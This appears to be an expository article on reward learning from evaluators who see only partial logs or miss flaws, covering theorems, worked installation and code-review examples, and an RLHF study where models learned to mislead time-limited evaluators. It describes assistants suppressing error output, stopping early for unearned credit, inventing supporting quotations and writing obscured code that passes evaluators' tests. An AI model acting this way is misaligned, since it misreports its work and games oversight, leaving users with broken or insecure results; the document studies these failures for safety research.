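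An evaluator who knows about the problem can't always prevent it by changing her answers. Suppose one outcome is visible and worth 0, while two others, worth 1 and 10, produce identical logs. The best policy is to aim for the 10, which fails one time in twenty and gives the visible 0, so it is worth 9.5 on average. Whatever the evaluator answers, the learner will give the two identical logs the same value. If that value is higher than the visible outcome's, the learner aims for the outcome worth 1, because that produces the favoured log every time. If it is lower, the learner aims for the outcome worth 0.

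### Quiet success and verbose logs

In a second installation example, the assistant has nothing to suppress. It installs Python and can then install NumPy, a package for numerical work. A working NumPy adds 5 to the reward, and a failed attempt subtracts 1. By default the command prints only errors, so a successful installation leaves the same log as not trying. The assistant can also ask for verbose output, which proves that the installation worked. This subtracts r from the reward because it fills the log with text that the evaluator would rather not see.

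Let t be the evaluator's trust, the probability she assigns to a silent success when the log mentions only Python. With r = 1 and a success probability of 0.5, and counting from when Python is installed, a default installation is truly worth 2.0, a verbose one 1.5 and stopping 0. To the evaluator, stopping looks worth 5t and the verbose installation 1.5. If her trust is above 0.3, a learner that assumes she sees everything will have the assistant stop and get credit for a package it never installed. Below 0.3, the learner will have the assistant use verbose logging.

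The assistant never chooses the default installation. A successful default installation leaves the same log as stopping, and a failed one leaves a worse log, so on average it always looks worse than stopping. With a trust of 0.9, the learned policy shows both failures at once, because the evaluator overestimates stopping by 4.5 and stopping also avoids the small underestimate that default installation would have caused.

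### When the learner knows what the evaluator believes

So far the learner has been misspecified. Lang and colleagues then give it the correct B, tell it which log the evaluator saw, and ask what it could determine from unlimited comparisons. Their answer uses two matrices. B turns returns into the return the evaluator expects from each log, and Γ turns a reward for each state into a return for each trajectory by adding up the rewards along the way.

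Two sets follow from these matrices. The kernel of B, written ker B, contains every change G′ to the returns for which B·G′ = 0. Such a change may raise some trajectories and lower others, but it leaves the expected return of every log as it was. The image of Γ, written im Γ, contains every return function that some assignment of state rewards can produce. The theorem is that a return function G̃ fits all the feedback exactly when

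G̃ = G + G′ + c, with G′ in ker B ∩ im Γ,

where c is a constant. The intersection ker B ∩ im Γ is the ambiguity. The return function is identifiable if the only thing in it is zero.

The evaluator's choice frequencies determine B·G up to a constant. Her choices depend on G only through B·G, so no analysis of them can reveal more about G. Only a restriction on G itself can rule out more possibilities, such as the assumption that returns are sums of state rewards.

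In the CUDA example, an open success and a suppressed success leave the same log. Suppose the evaluator thinks them equally likely when she reads it (w = 0.5). Add 4 to the value of a suppressed success and subtract 4 from that of an open one. The log still looks worth 11 to her, so none of her comparisons change. With a success probability of 0.5 and r = 1, the returns become:

| Policy | Under the true values | After the change |
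|---|---|---|
| Install openly | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5 | 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × (−4) = 1.5 |
| Install with errors suppressed | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3.0 | 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × (−5) = 5.0 |

A learner that settles on the changed values will hide errors, even though its model of the evaluator is perfect. This happens with any shift above 0.5, however large.

Early stops and silent failures also create ambiguity. Three pairs of trajectories share a log, so ker B has three independent directions. The assumption about sums removes one of them, because the learner can tell from the open failures, which the evaluator can identify, that having the drivers adds 1, and it can apply this to the cases she can't see. One of the remaining directions raises the value of early stops and lowers the value of silent failures. With a suspicion of 0.5, adding 3 to every early stop and subtracting 3 from every silent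 failure would change none of the evaluator's comparisons. Stopping after the drivers would then be worth 4, and the learner would never attempt CUDA.

Printing the commands in the log along with their output would give each trajectory a different log. This would remove the ambiguity, as long as the evaluator understands what `2> /dev/null` does.

### Why the NumPy example has no ambiguity

The NumPy example also has two trajectories with the same log, yet the evaluator's comparisons determine all the returns. When a deterministic log merges trajectories, ker B always contains a nonzero element, because there are fewer logs than trajectories. In this example, however, zero is the only element in both ker B and im Γ.

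The learner can calculate the value of stopping after Python from three other trajectories whose logs the evaluator understands:

return of Python then stopping = return of Python then a failed NumPy attempt + return of stopping at once − return of a failed NumPy attempt at once.

The last two terms cancel out the effect of the failure. Once the learner has the value of stopping, it can calculate the value of a quiet success from the log that both share. With a trust of 0.1, for example, that log looks worth 0.5 (again counting from when Python is in place). Stopping contributes nothing, so a success must be worth 0.5/0.1 = 5.

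The same method fails for CUDA because open success and suppressed success each occur in only one trajectory, so no other log helps determine how they differ. It would also fail for NumPy if the evaluator's values weren't additive, for instance if an error bothered her more once Python was working. It doesn't help in single-step tasks either, such as choosing one of several options, because any set of returns is then a possible set of rewards. Judging a language model's whole answer as one step is a task of this kind.

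### Noise and delay

Random errors in the observation channel can do less damage than a log that always leaves out the same thing. Suppose option a is worth −1 and option b is worth 2, and the evaluator sees a signal that names the right option two thirds of the time. If she considers both equally likely beforehand, her belief matrix is

B = (2/3, 1/3; 1/3, 2/3),

with one row for each signal. She expects 0 after a signal for a, and 1 after a signal for b. The difference between the signals is a third of the difference between the options, so a learner that knows B only has to multiply by three.

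The learner doesn't need to know which signals she received. If it knows only which options were actually on offer, it will find that she picks b in 58% of choices between a and b. From this and the known error rate, it can work out how she would choose between the signals, and then the values. A learner that ignored the errors would infer a difference in value of 0.31 instead of 3. It would still rank the two options correctly, but it would badly misjudge any gamble that involved a third option.

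Lang and colleagues prove that this works whenever the matrix of signal probabilities is invertible and the evaluator reasons by Bayes' rule from beliefs that rule nothing out. It isn't enough that each option produces signals in different proportions. Suppose there are three options and three signals, with these probabilities:

| | Signal 1 | Signal 2 | Signal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
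| Option 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Option 3 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 |

The third row is the average of the first two, so a single signal can't distinguish option 3 from a coin toss between options 1 and 2. Someone who watched the same option many times would soon learn which it was, but the evaluator judges from one signal at a time, so her comparisons leave the values ambiguous.

An evaluator can also use timing to tell hidden events apart, much as the robot arm used the length of a grab to infer how firmly a person was holding a ball. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, two hidden states look identical but tend to last for different lengths of time. Suppose an assistant sometimes goes silent, either to make a backup or to clear a cache, with equal probability. At each step, a backup has an 80% chance of continuing, and clearing the cache has a 20% chance. If the silence lasts one step, the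 evaluator gives a backup a 20% probability. If it lasts two, she gives it 50%, because longer silences are more typical of backups.

Let x be the value of each step of backup and y the value of each step of clearing the cache, with no discounting. The evaluator estimates that a one-step silence is worth 0.2x + 0.8y and a two-step silence is worth x + y, which gives the learner two equations. People with values (5, 0) and (0, 1.25) would both value the short silence at 1, but they would value the long one at 5 and 1.25 respectively. If the two activities lasted equally long on average, the second equation would be a multiple of the first and the ambiguity would return. The example assumes that the evaluator knows the durations and updates her beliefs correctly.

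### When modelling beliefs does worse than ignoring them

When several return functions fit the feedback, the theorem identifies them but does not determine which one the learner will pick. Modeling the evaluator correctly can then lead to a worse policy than naively assuming that she sees everything.

Suppose options a and b are each worth 0 and leave the same log, while option c is worth 1 and leaves its own log. When the evaluator sees the shared log, she thinks a and b are equally likely. The naive learner assigns 0 to both, which happens to be right, and chooses c. The learner with the correct B can infer only that a and b average 0. It may assign 2 to a and −2 to b, and then it will choose a. In a similar example, some return function that fits the feedback ranks one of the options that share a log first, even if that option is the worst of the three.

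The naive learner does well here because it gives trajectories with the same log the same value, and in this example their values are in fact equal. An engineer could make the better-informed learner do the same by default wherever the feedback doesn't determine how the trajectories compare. For CUDA, this default would correctly treat open and suppressed successes as equally good. But it would also treat a hidden failure and an early stop as equally good, which is the mistake that made hiding attractive. Lang and colleagues leave open how to choose safely among the candidates, but suggest looking for learners that act conservatively when the candidates conflict.

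### The experiments

Lang and colleagues trained both kinds of learner on the two installation examples, with r = 1 throughout. The learner that knows B predicts each choice from the returns the evaluator expects, and adjusts its rewards until the predictions match her choices. The table shows the policy each learner learned after the drivers or Python were in place. The true expected returns are in brackets, and for NumPy they are counted from the moment Python is in place.

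| Task, chance of success and evaluator's belief | Best policy | Learner that assumes she sees everything | Learner that knows B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50%, suspicion 0.5 | Install openly (3.5) | Suppress errors (3.0) | Suppress errors (3.0) |
| CUDA, 10%, suspicion 0.9 | Stop (1.0) | Install openly (−2.5) | Stop (1.0) |
| NumPy, 50%, trust 0.9 | Default installation (2.0) | Stop (0) | Default installation (2.0) |
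| NumPy, 50%, trust 0.1 | Default installation (2.0) | Verbose installation (1.5) | Default installation (2.0) |

Knowing B helped in three of the four cases, but only the two NumPy results follow from the theory. In both CUDA cases, several return functions fit the feedback but have different optimal policies. Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the second row to luck.

They also varied the penalty and the evaluator's beliefs for the naive learner. In the CUDA example, its behaviour switched exactly where the formula 5/(5 + r) predicts. In the NumPy example, the learner's behaviour matched the theory in all but four settings, where it used verbose logging although the formula predicted it would stop.

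These experiments check the mathematics but don't measure how often such failures occur in practice. The evaluator was a formula, and the learners trained on its exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of trajectories, so there was no sampling error. Each learner stored a separate reward for every state instead of using a neural network that has to generalize. All ten training runs in each setting gave the same policy. Separate experiments used real evaluators, who make mistakes that no belief matrix accounts for.

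### If the learner's belief matrix is slightly wrong

Nobody could write down a real evaluator's B exactly, so it matters how much a small mistake costs. Suppose the learner uses a slightly wrong matrix that differs from B by at most ρ, where the size of a matrix is the most it can stretch a list of numbers. If there is no ambiguity and ρ is small enough, Lang and colleagues prove that

‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ × ‖G‖ × Q(X, Y), with Q(X, Y) = XY(12XY² + 1).

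Y is the size of B when applied only to returns that are sums of state rewards. X measures how hard B is to undo, and it becomes very large when some change to the returns barely affects what the evaluator expects. The error in any policy's expected return has the same upper limit.

If B is square and invertible, a simpler bound on the error is 2ρ × ‖B‖ × ‖G‖ × ‖B⁻¹‖². For the noisy signals above, this equals 18ρ‖G‖. If the learner assumes the signal is right 70% of the time instead of two thirds, the bound is about 2.7. The actual error is about 0.35, because the learner infers values of −0.75 and 1.75 instead of −1 and 2.

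Now suppose the signal is right only 51% of the time. The evaluator's expectations barely differ between the two signals, and the learner has to multiply that difference by 50 to recover the true difference in value. If it assumes the signal is right 52% of the time, it will multiply by 25 and get half the true difference. If it assumes 49%, it will rank the options in the wrong order. The theorem doesn't cover mistakes this large relative to the signal, and no useful guarantee could.

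The NumPy example is fragile in the same way when the evaluator has little trust. If the true trust is 0.1, a learner that assumes 0.13 calculates that a quiet success is worth 0.5/0.13, or about 3.8. A verbose success is visibly worth 4, so the learner switches to verbose logging. If the true trust is 0.9, the learner would choose the default installation whatever positive trust it assumed.

The bound also assumes exact choice frequencies. Zolnouri and Cayci prove a bound that accounts for a limited number of comparisons, and they note that a further term could extend it to rewards that aren't a weighted sum of known features. In the CUDA example, even with a more accurate B, the learner could still add 4 to one kind of success and subtract 4 from the other.

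For larger tasks, the main obstacle is the belief matrix, which needs a column for every trajectory. An assistant that runs a few dozen commands has more possible trajectories than anyone could list. People also don't form beliefs about whole trajectories. Someone reading an installation log wonders whether CUDA works and whether the assistant hid an error. Lang and colleagues therefore recommend modelling expectations about the features that matter, as Lang and Forré later did for the robot hand. Lang and colleagues also mention two ways to rely less on such a model. Developers could combine some evaluations that use full access to the terminal with cheaper ones based on logs. The evaluator could also ask the assistant what happened, but this works only if the developers can get it to answer truthfully.

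## A code reviewer who does not notice a vulnerability

A programmer reviews code that an AI assistant wrote. The assistant hides nothing and she reads every line, but one line builds a database query out of whatever a visitor types into a web form. An attacker could use it to read the whole database. She doesn't notice the vulnerability and approves the code.

A fuller log would have helped in the installation example, but the code reviewer already sees everything. Information is lost only because her beliefs don't distinguish code with the vulnerability from code without it. Lang and Forré designed their framework to include such cases. Their example is someone who can read an entire attempted proof of a mathematical conjecture and still be unable to tell whether it is correct.

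### Feature strengths and feature beliefs

In the framework, every trajectory ξ has a list of feature strengths, λ(ξ), which records how far each feature is really present. For code, the features might be that it works, that it is easy to read and that it contains a vulnerability. The person places a value on each feature, and the return is the weighted sum:

G(ξ) = λ₁(ξ)R₁ + λ₂(ξ)R₂ + …

The person may be unable to work out the true strengths. What she has are her feature beliefs after seeing an observation o, written ε(o). As with the robot hand, her feedback is the same sum with her beliefs in place of the truth:

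G_O(o) = ε₁(o)R₁ + ε₂(o)R₂ + …

ε can differ from λ even when the reviewer observes the whole trajectory. Feature beliefs can also be inconsistent, whereas a belief matrix distributes probability over possible trajectories. For example, a tired reviewer may believe both that a program handles every input and that it crashes on an empty one.

Lang and Forré assume that the learner knows λ, ε and the feedback, so only the values R are unknown. They also treat the feedback as a number for each observation, although real evaluators usually make comparisons, which reveal only differences between those numbers. In this example, the learner could recover the numbers from comparisons with an empty file. An empty file has none of the features, so the reviewer would rate it zero whatever her values are. The difference between any block of code and the empty file is therefore that block's rating.

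### Four stories and a child's values

In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a child judges four stories, and the child's values for four features are (−2, 2, 1, −1). Suppose the features are that a story is scary, funny, about animals and long, and that the child believes the following:

| Story | Scary | Funny | Animals | Long | Child's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipwreck | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
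| Farm | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Circus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ghost | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row is an equation. Subtracting the shipwreck's equation from the circus's gives funny − scary = 4, and the ghost story gives scary + funny = 0. So funny is worth 2 and scary is worth −2. The shipwreck then gives −1 for long, and the farm gives 1 for animals.

This works because the rows are independent, meaning that no row is a sum of multiples of the others. Suppose the child had believed that the fourth story was scary and about animals. That row equals the shipwreck row plus the farm row minus the circus row, so the learner could have predicted its rating (−3 + 3 − 1 = −1) without asking. The four ratings would then have given the learner only three independent equations.

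The child's beliefs don't have to be accurate. Perhaps the ghost story isn't funny, and the child mistook the ghost for a clown. A learner that knows this still recovers all four values, and can work out that the story is really worth −2 by the child's own standards. A learner that assumes the child understood the story would replace the last equation with scary = 0. It would then get all four values wrong, calculating (0, 4, −1, −3), and conclude that the child dislikes animals.

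### Four blocks of code with an unnoticed flaw

Lang and Forré's code example has four blocks of code, and the reviewer never notices a vulnerability in any of them. Suppose she values working code at 3, readable code at 1 and a vulnerability at −10. With the features in that order, the blocks might look like this:

| Block | True features | Her beliefs | Her rating | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
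| A | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| B | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | 3 | −7 |
| C | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| D | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | 4 | −6 |

A learner that knows the reviewer's beliefs can infer the value 3 from block B and the value 1 from block C. The value of a vulnerability is multiplied by zero in every equation, so it could be any number. For example, the values (3, 1, 10) fit all four ratings exactly. A learner that settled on them would value block D at 14 and train the assistant to put vulnerabilities in its code.

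The learner can again infer the value of a vulnerability if the reviewer rates one more block and notices the flaw in it. Suppose block E works, is hard to read and has a vulnerability that she spots, and she rates it −7. Since working code is worth 3, the vulnerability must be worth −10. The learner can now apply this value to blocks B and D, where she missed the vulnerability.

The learner would get the same equation if block E were safe and the reviewer wrongly believed it had a vulnerability, because her belief would still be (1, 0, 1) and her rating would still be −7. Developers could therefore show her code with a flaw that any programmer would recognize, or describe such code and ask her to rate it. The framework allows this because observations can include simulated situations used only to probe the person's opinion.

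In principle, the learner can infer the penalty for a vulnerability even if the reviewer only suspects one. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that a working, unreadable block has a vulnerability, she rates it 2 instead of 3, and the learner divides the missing point by 0.1 to get a penalty of 10. But the learner needs the probability she assigned, just as it needed the evaluator's trust in the NumPy example. If it assumed 20%, it would infer a penalty of 5.

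### When the learner assumes she saw the flaw

Now take a learner that has a security scanner and lists the features of every block correctly, but assumes that the reviewer knows them too. In Lang and Forré's terms, it sets ε equal to λ. From the first four blocks it gets these equations:

- Block A: works + readable = 4
- Block B: works + vulnerability = 3
- Block C: readable = 1
- Block D: works + readable + vulnerability = 4

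From blocks A and C, the learner infers a value of 3 for working code and 1 for readable code. Blocks B and D then both imply a value of zero for a vulnerability. Because the equations agree exactly, the learner cannot detect from the data that its assumption is false, and more blocks with unnoticed flaws would only make it more confident.

The reviewer gives the same rating to two blocks of code that differ only in a flaw she can't see. A learner that wrongly assumes she sees everything infers that the flaw doesn't matter to her, and its estimate is precise. A learner that accounts for her missing the flaw can't estimate its value to her from these ratings.

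Valuing vulnerabilities at zero is less alarming than rewarding them, but it is still dangerous if insecure code has some other advantage. For example, checking user input takes extra lines and may make a program harder to read. The mistaken learner would then choose readable code with a vulnerability, which it values at 4, over less readable code without one, which it values at 3. The reviewer's values for them are −6 and 3, respectively.

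The better-informed learner might make the same choice. Many learning methods penalize large weights, which would also set the undetermined value to zero. But if this learner is built to check, it can detect that no rating gives information about vulnerabilities and request feedback on them.

Real reviewers notice some vulnerabilities. Suppose each vulnerability is worth −10 to a reviewer, but she notices only one in ten, and the learner assumes she notices them all. On average, a vulnerability lowers her rating by 1, so the learner infers a value of −1. The sign is right, but the learner will accept a vulnerability in return for anything worth more than 1 to her. If the learner knows how often she notices vulnerabilities, it can divide by 0.1 and recover −10, without knowing which ones she noticed. This works only if the vulnerabilities she notices are typical. If she notices one worth −10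 and misses nine others worth −2 each, the learner will value all ten at −10.

### When the beliefs are varied enough

To state the general condition, Lang and Forré collect the feature beliefs for all observations into a matrix E, and the true feature strengths of all possible trajectories into a matrix Λ. Then G_O = E·R and G = Λ·R. Let V be the set of values that the designer considers possible before seeing any feedback. A change K to the values leaves all the feedback as it was when E·K = 0, and it changes the returns by Λ·K. The ambiguity is therefore

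Λ(ker E ∩ V),

which has much the same form as the ambiguity for a belief matrix. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when this contains only zero.

Their theorem gives a sufficient condition. A model is complete if the person's feature beliefs span the true feature strengths of every possible trajectory, or in symbols

λ(ξ) ∈ span{ε(o) : o is an observation} for every possible ξ.

The span contains everything that can be made by adding and subtracting multiples of the beliefs. If λ(ξ) = c₁ε(o₁) + c₂ε(o₂) + …, then multiplying both sides by the values gives

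G(ξ) = c₁G_O(o₁) + c₂G_O(o₂) + …,

so the learner can calculate the true return from the feedback alone. Block D, for instance, has true features (1, 1, 1). That is her belief about block E plus her belief about block C, so the block is really worth −7 + 1 = −6, although she rated it 4. If the designer places no restriction on the values, the condition is also necessary.

The learner doesn't have to identify each of the reviewer's values to satisfy them all. If every possible program either connects to the internet and keeps a log or does neither, the feedback need not show how the reviewer feels about each feature separately. This no longer holds once the assistant learns to write programs that connect without logging.

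Mistaken beliefs can even help a learner separate two preferences. In the town where larger flats are always quieter, suppose the flat-hunter sees a main road on an old map and wrongly believes that one large flat is noisy. Her opinion of that flat then reflects a combination of size and noise that no flat in the town has. A learner that has information about her mistake can use this opinion to separate how much she values size from how much she values quiet. It couldn't do so if all her beliefs were accurate.

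One way to supervise a capable assistant is to collect feedback only on tasks that people can judge correctly, and hope that the learned values carry over to harder ones. The reviewer's beliefs about short programs may be accurate, in which case ε and λ agree. By the theorem, her values then carry over to long programs if the short ones contain enough combinations of the same features. But some flaws appear only in large systems, such as two services that each assume the other has checked a password. If no short program makes her think of that flaw, her feedback leaves its value undetermined.

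### Using prior knowledge in place of feedback

A designer can also make a model complete by narrowing V. Suppose the same vulnerability can occur on a website's login page, which the reviewer reads carefully, or on its search page, which she skims. The learner treats these as two features. The reviewer always notices the first and never the second, so her ratings give −10 for the login page and nothing for the search page.

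If the designer knows that she minds the two equally, V contains only values in which they are equal, so the learner can infer −10 for the search page as well. Any change in the values that keeps the feedback the same must keep the login page's value the same. To stay in V, it must then keep the search page's value the same too.

Lang and Forré mention symmetries of the environment as a source of such knowledge. If a person wants the same things from a cleaning robot in a room and in its mirror image, feedback about one side of the room also applies to the other. But the knowledge has to be correct. If the search page connects to medical records and a flaw there is worth −50, the ratings will never show that the −10 is wrong, because the reviewer never notices a flaw there.

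### Models that cover the true one

Nobody has a list of the features a reviewer cares about, let alone her exact belief in each. Lang and Forré therefore ask how far a usable model can differ from the true one. They say that a model covers the true belief model if it can represent every combination of returns and feedback that the true one allows. With hats for the learner's version, this means that for every R in V there must be some R̂ in V̂ such that

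Λ̂·R̂ = Λ·R and Ê·R̂ = E·R.

If the learner's model covers the true one and is complete, the learner can pick any R̂ that fits the feedback, and Λ̂·R̂ will be the person's true return function. The model's features can be quite different from hers.

Lang and Forré illustrate this with a grid world and a person whose features are symmetry-invariant. This means that rotating or reflecting the grid doesn't change the features' strengths. Suppose the grid is three-by-three and the person thinks only about how many steps a robot spends in corners, along edges and in the centre. The learner isn't given this information. It uses nine features, one per square, and assumes only that rotating or reflecting the grid doesn't change the rewards.

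That assumption makes the four corners equal in value, and likewise the four edge squares, which leaves three unknowns instead of nine. Three observations with independent beliefs are enough to find them. Some errors in the learner's model of her beliefs are also harmless. Suppose she believes the robot spent two steps in some corner and one in the centre, but the learner assumes she believes the two steps were in the top left corner. Either way, her feedback is twice the value of a corner plus the value of the centre.

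Without the symmetry assumption, the nine-feature model would still cover hers, since it could represent everything hers can. But it would need up to nine independent observations to be complete. In general, adding features makes a model more likely to cover the true one, but the feedback then has to determine a value for each new feature.

Covering also can't make up for something the person never notices. If some change to her true values would alter the returns without altering her feedback, a covering model can represent that change too, so it can't be complete either. In the code example with only the first four blocks, no covering model is complete.

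### Mimicking the reviewer with a foundation model

A foundation model is a large neural network, such as a language model, that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks. Lang and Forré propose using its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, as the features of a covering belief model. The original network would process the code, and its activations would serve as the true feature strengths. Developers would adapt a copy to interpret the code as the reviewer does, and the copy's activations would serve as her feature beliefs. The learner would fit a weighted sum of the copy's activations to her ratings, then apply the same weights to the original network's activations.

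In a simplified version of the example that leaves out readability, the network represents a block of code by two numbers, x = works + vulnerability and y = works − vulnerability. Neither number corresponds to anything the reviewer thinks about.

| Working code | Activations of the original copy | Activations of the adapted copy | Her rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vulnerability | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 3 |
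| Vulnerability that she notices | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | −7 |
| Vulnerability that she misses | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | 3 |

Fitting the ratings to the adapted copy's activations gives weights of −3.5 for x and 6.5 for y, and the learner doesn't need a feature called "vulnerability" to do this. With these weights, the original copy's activations for the missed vulnerability give −7, the rating she would have given if she had noticed it.

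The adapted copy must miss what the reviewer misses. If the copy represents the third block as (2, 0), the learner has two different ratings for identical activations. If the data contained only unnoticed flaws, the learner would fit weights of 1.5 and 1.5, which make a vulnerability worth zero, and so repeat the earlier learner's mistake.

The numbers must also mean the same thing in both copies. Lang and Forré prove that covering holds exactly when a suitable translation exists between the two models. In practice, the same linear formula has to turn the network's activations into the person's features, both for what happened and for what she believes. If the adaptation swapped the roles of x and y, the learner would fit weights of 6.5 for x and −3.5 for y. Applying these weights to the original copy would give working code with a vulnerability a value of 13.

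Lang and Forré are somewhat encouraged by research on sparse autoencoders, tools that translate a language model's activations into features that people can interpret. The translation is close to linear, although the usual versions also set weak signals to zero. This supports the idea that a network's activations contain human concepts in roughly the right form, but it doesn't show that an adapted copy would contain the reviewer's beliefs about those concepts.

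### What still needs testing

Some evidence on whether language models can represent another person's ignorance comes from the false-belief task. In a typical version, one person puts an object in a box and leaves, another person moves it, and the model must predict where the first person will look. Trott, Taylor and colleagues, in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 models with downloadable weights and found that 34% were sensitive to what the character would know. None fully accounted for the effect of this knowledge on people's answers. The strongest current models may well do better, but the task is also much easier than predicting which flaws a particular reviewer will overlook, because the story states that the character was away when the object was moved, whereas the reviewer has read the flawed line and still missed the flaw.

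Developers could measure her beliefs more directly by planting known flaws in some blocks, asking her to rate each block, and then asking her to list the flaws she found. The lists would give the learner evidence about her beliefs separate from her ratings, but only for the flaws the developers thought to plant.

The assumption that values add up is also doubtful for code. A vulnerability in a program that doesn't work may not bother the reviewer, because nobody will use the program. If she only ever spots vulnerabilities in broken code, and they don't lower her ratings, a learner that assumes additive values will infer that she wouldn't mind them in working code either. An engineer can fix this by adding a feature for code that both works and has a vulnerability, but the feedback then has to determine that feature's value too. Three yes-or-no features have seven combinations with at least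 one feature present, and twenty have more than a million.

A learner that lacks a feature can sometimes detect that something is wrong. If it has no feature for readability, blocks that look identical to it will get different ratings. The learner that assumed the reviewer saw every flaw could not detect its mistake.

No published experiment seems to have built a belief model from a foundation model and used it to recover someone's values yet. Lang and Forré still describe the proposal as preliminary in the version of the paper published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. Lang's doctoral thesis, *Mathematical developments in abstract information theory and safe reward learning* (2026), includes the work as a chapter, and its abstract also mentions an outline of how to put the proposal into practice.

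*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper, proposed adjusting the usual sigmoid formula to allow for what annotators know and how well they judge. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) found in a human study that people's beliefs about the abilities of the system they are training affect the preferences they give. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) showed that misconceptions about how an environment works also affect people's feedback, and that standard methods can mistake these misconceptions for preferences. These studies make it more plausible that beliefs matter in practice, but they don't test whether a learner could model a reviewer's blind spots well enough to correct for them.

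## Evaluators with too little time to check an answer

Many evaluators have the whole text in front of them but no time to read it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on rewards that imitate hurried judgements. The models hardly became more accurate, but people approved more of their wrong answers. The models were small even for 2024, and a later critique found serious problems in part of the training. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how this failure can arise than of how common it is today.

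### Three minutes for an answer and ten for a program

The reading task used QuALITY, a collection of long passages with questions about them. The passages average about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words. For each question, the model chose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and wrote an argument for its choice. Three to five readers with no time limit had already established which answer was correct. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program for a problem from APPS, a set of coding challenges. Each problem had an average of 34 tests, and a program counted as correct if it passed all of them.

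Wen and colleagues hired 35 native English speakers on the freelance site Upwork to judge the answers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. Each had three minutes to read the argument, consult the passage and decide. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts, and a trial round had removed people who did careless work or simply agreed with the model.

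These evaluators judged 250 questions per task, before and after training. Training requires many more verdicts, so the rewards came from automatic substitutes. For the reading task, one reward model learned from people's verdicts on answers with arguments, and another from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies. For the programming task, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study wrote only two or three simple tests per program. Passing the two easiest tests correlated more strongly with the evaluators' verdicts (0.59) than correctness did (0.49), and almost as strongly as one evaluator's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63).

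| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Share of verdicts that were wrong | Share of wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column, the false-positive rate, covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance after the model was trained. Evaluators put in at least as much effort as before. Readers used the full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

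When Wen and colleagues trained models with true correctness as the reward, accuracy improved and the false-positive rate rose much less. This suggests that most of the damage came from flaws in the imitated judgements rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

### How the errors became harder to see

Models invented quotations even before training, but those were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. After training, the invented quotations supported the chosen answer. One argument cited made-up statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and the evaluator gave them as a reason for agreeing. The trained models also picked real sentences that seemed to support a wrong answer, and they no longer contradicted themselves partway through an argument. Some arguments read smoothly but contained a subtle error about cause and effect.

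Programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the tests in APPS. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the APPS tests, but its code was clear enough for the evaluator to find the mistake. The trained models also made fewer of the obvious errors that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

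### A text that is available but mostly unread

At 250 words a minute, a reader gets through about a fifth of a QuALITY passage in three minutes, and less if she also reads the argument. The whole passage is on her screen, but she reads only the argument and whichever paragraphs she checks. The time limit restricts what she observes, just as a camera angle does. The argument also influences which paragraphs she checks, because its quotations suggest where to look.

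The evaluator fills in what she doesn't see with beliefs. Suppose she is initially undecided between two answers, A and B. She thinks a sentence picked at random from the relevant part of the passage would support A two thirds of the time if A is correct, and one third of the time if B is. The model shows her three sentences that support A. If they were a random sample, the odds would be 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1 in favor of A, and she should be 89% confident in it. But if a model arguing for A could have found three such sentences whichever answer was correct, they aren't evidence for either answer, and she should stay at 50%.

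*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes this mechanism for chatbots that tend to agree with their users. Someone who updates correctly by Bayes' rule still becomes overconfident if they treat selected examples as a fair sample. With more time, our reader could look for sentences the model left out, but only if it occurred to her that some might be missing. More time might not help at all with a subtle fallacy, or with a false belief about something she can see clearly, such as how a machine moves.

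Suppose another answer is correct and comes with an equally good argument. She is 89% confident in that one too, so on average both answers get the same label. A reward model trained on these labels will reward convincing arguments. This is deceptive inflation, as in the installation example.

Unlike the learner in the code example, this one has an accurate model of what the evaluator values, which is correct answers, but it can't identify which answers are correct. If it also has an accurate model of how easily she is persuaded, it can give her approval less weight, but it still can't identify which of two approved answers is wrong.

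### What the training left out

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported problems they had found while trying to build on the experiment. In the reading task, the reward models received only the question, the two answers and the argument, not the passage, so they had almost no basis for rewarding a correct answer over a well-argued wrong one. The model in training did receive the passage, but the software cut it off after fewer than 500 tokens. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, and it judged that 86–88% of them didn't contain enough information to settle the question. When they reran the original training, the resulting models answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

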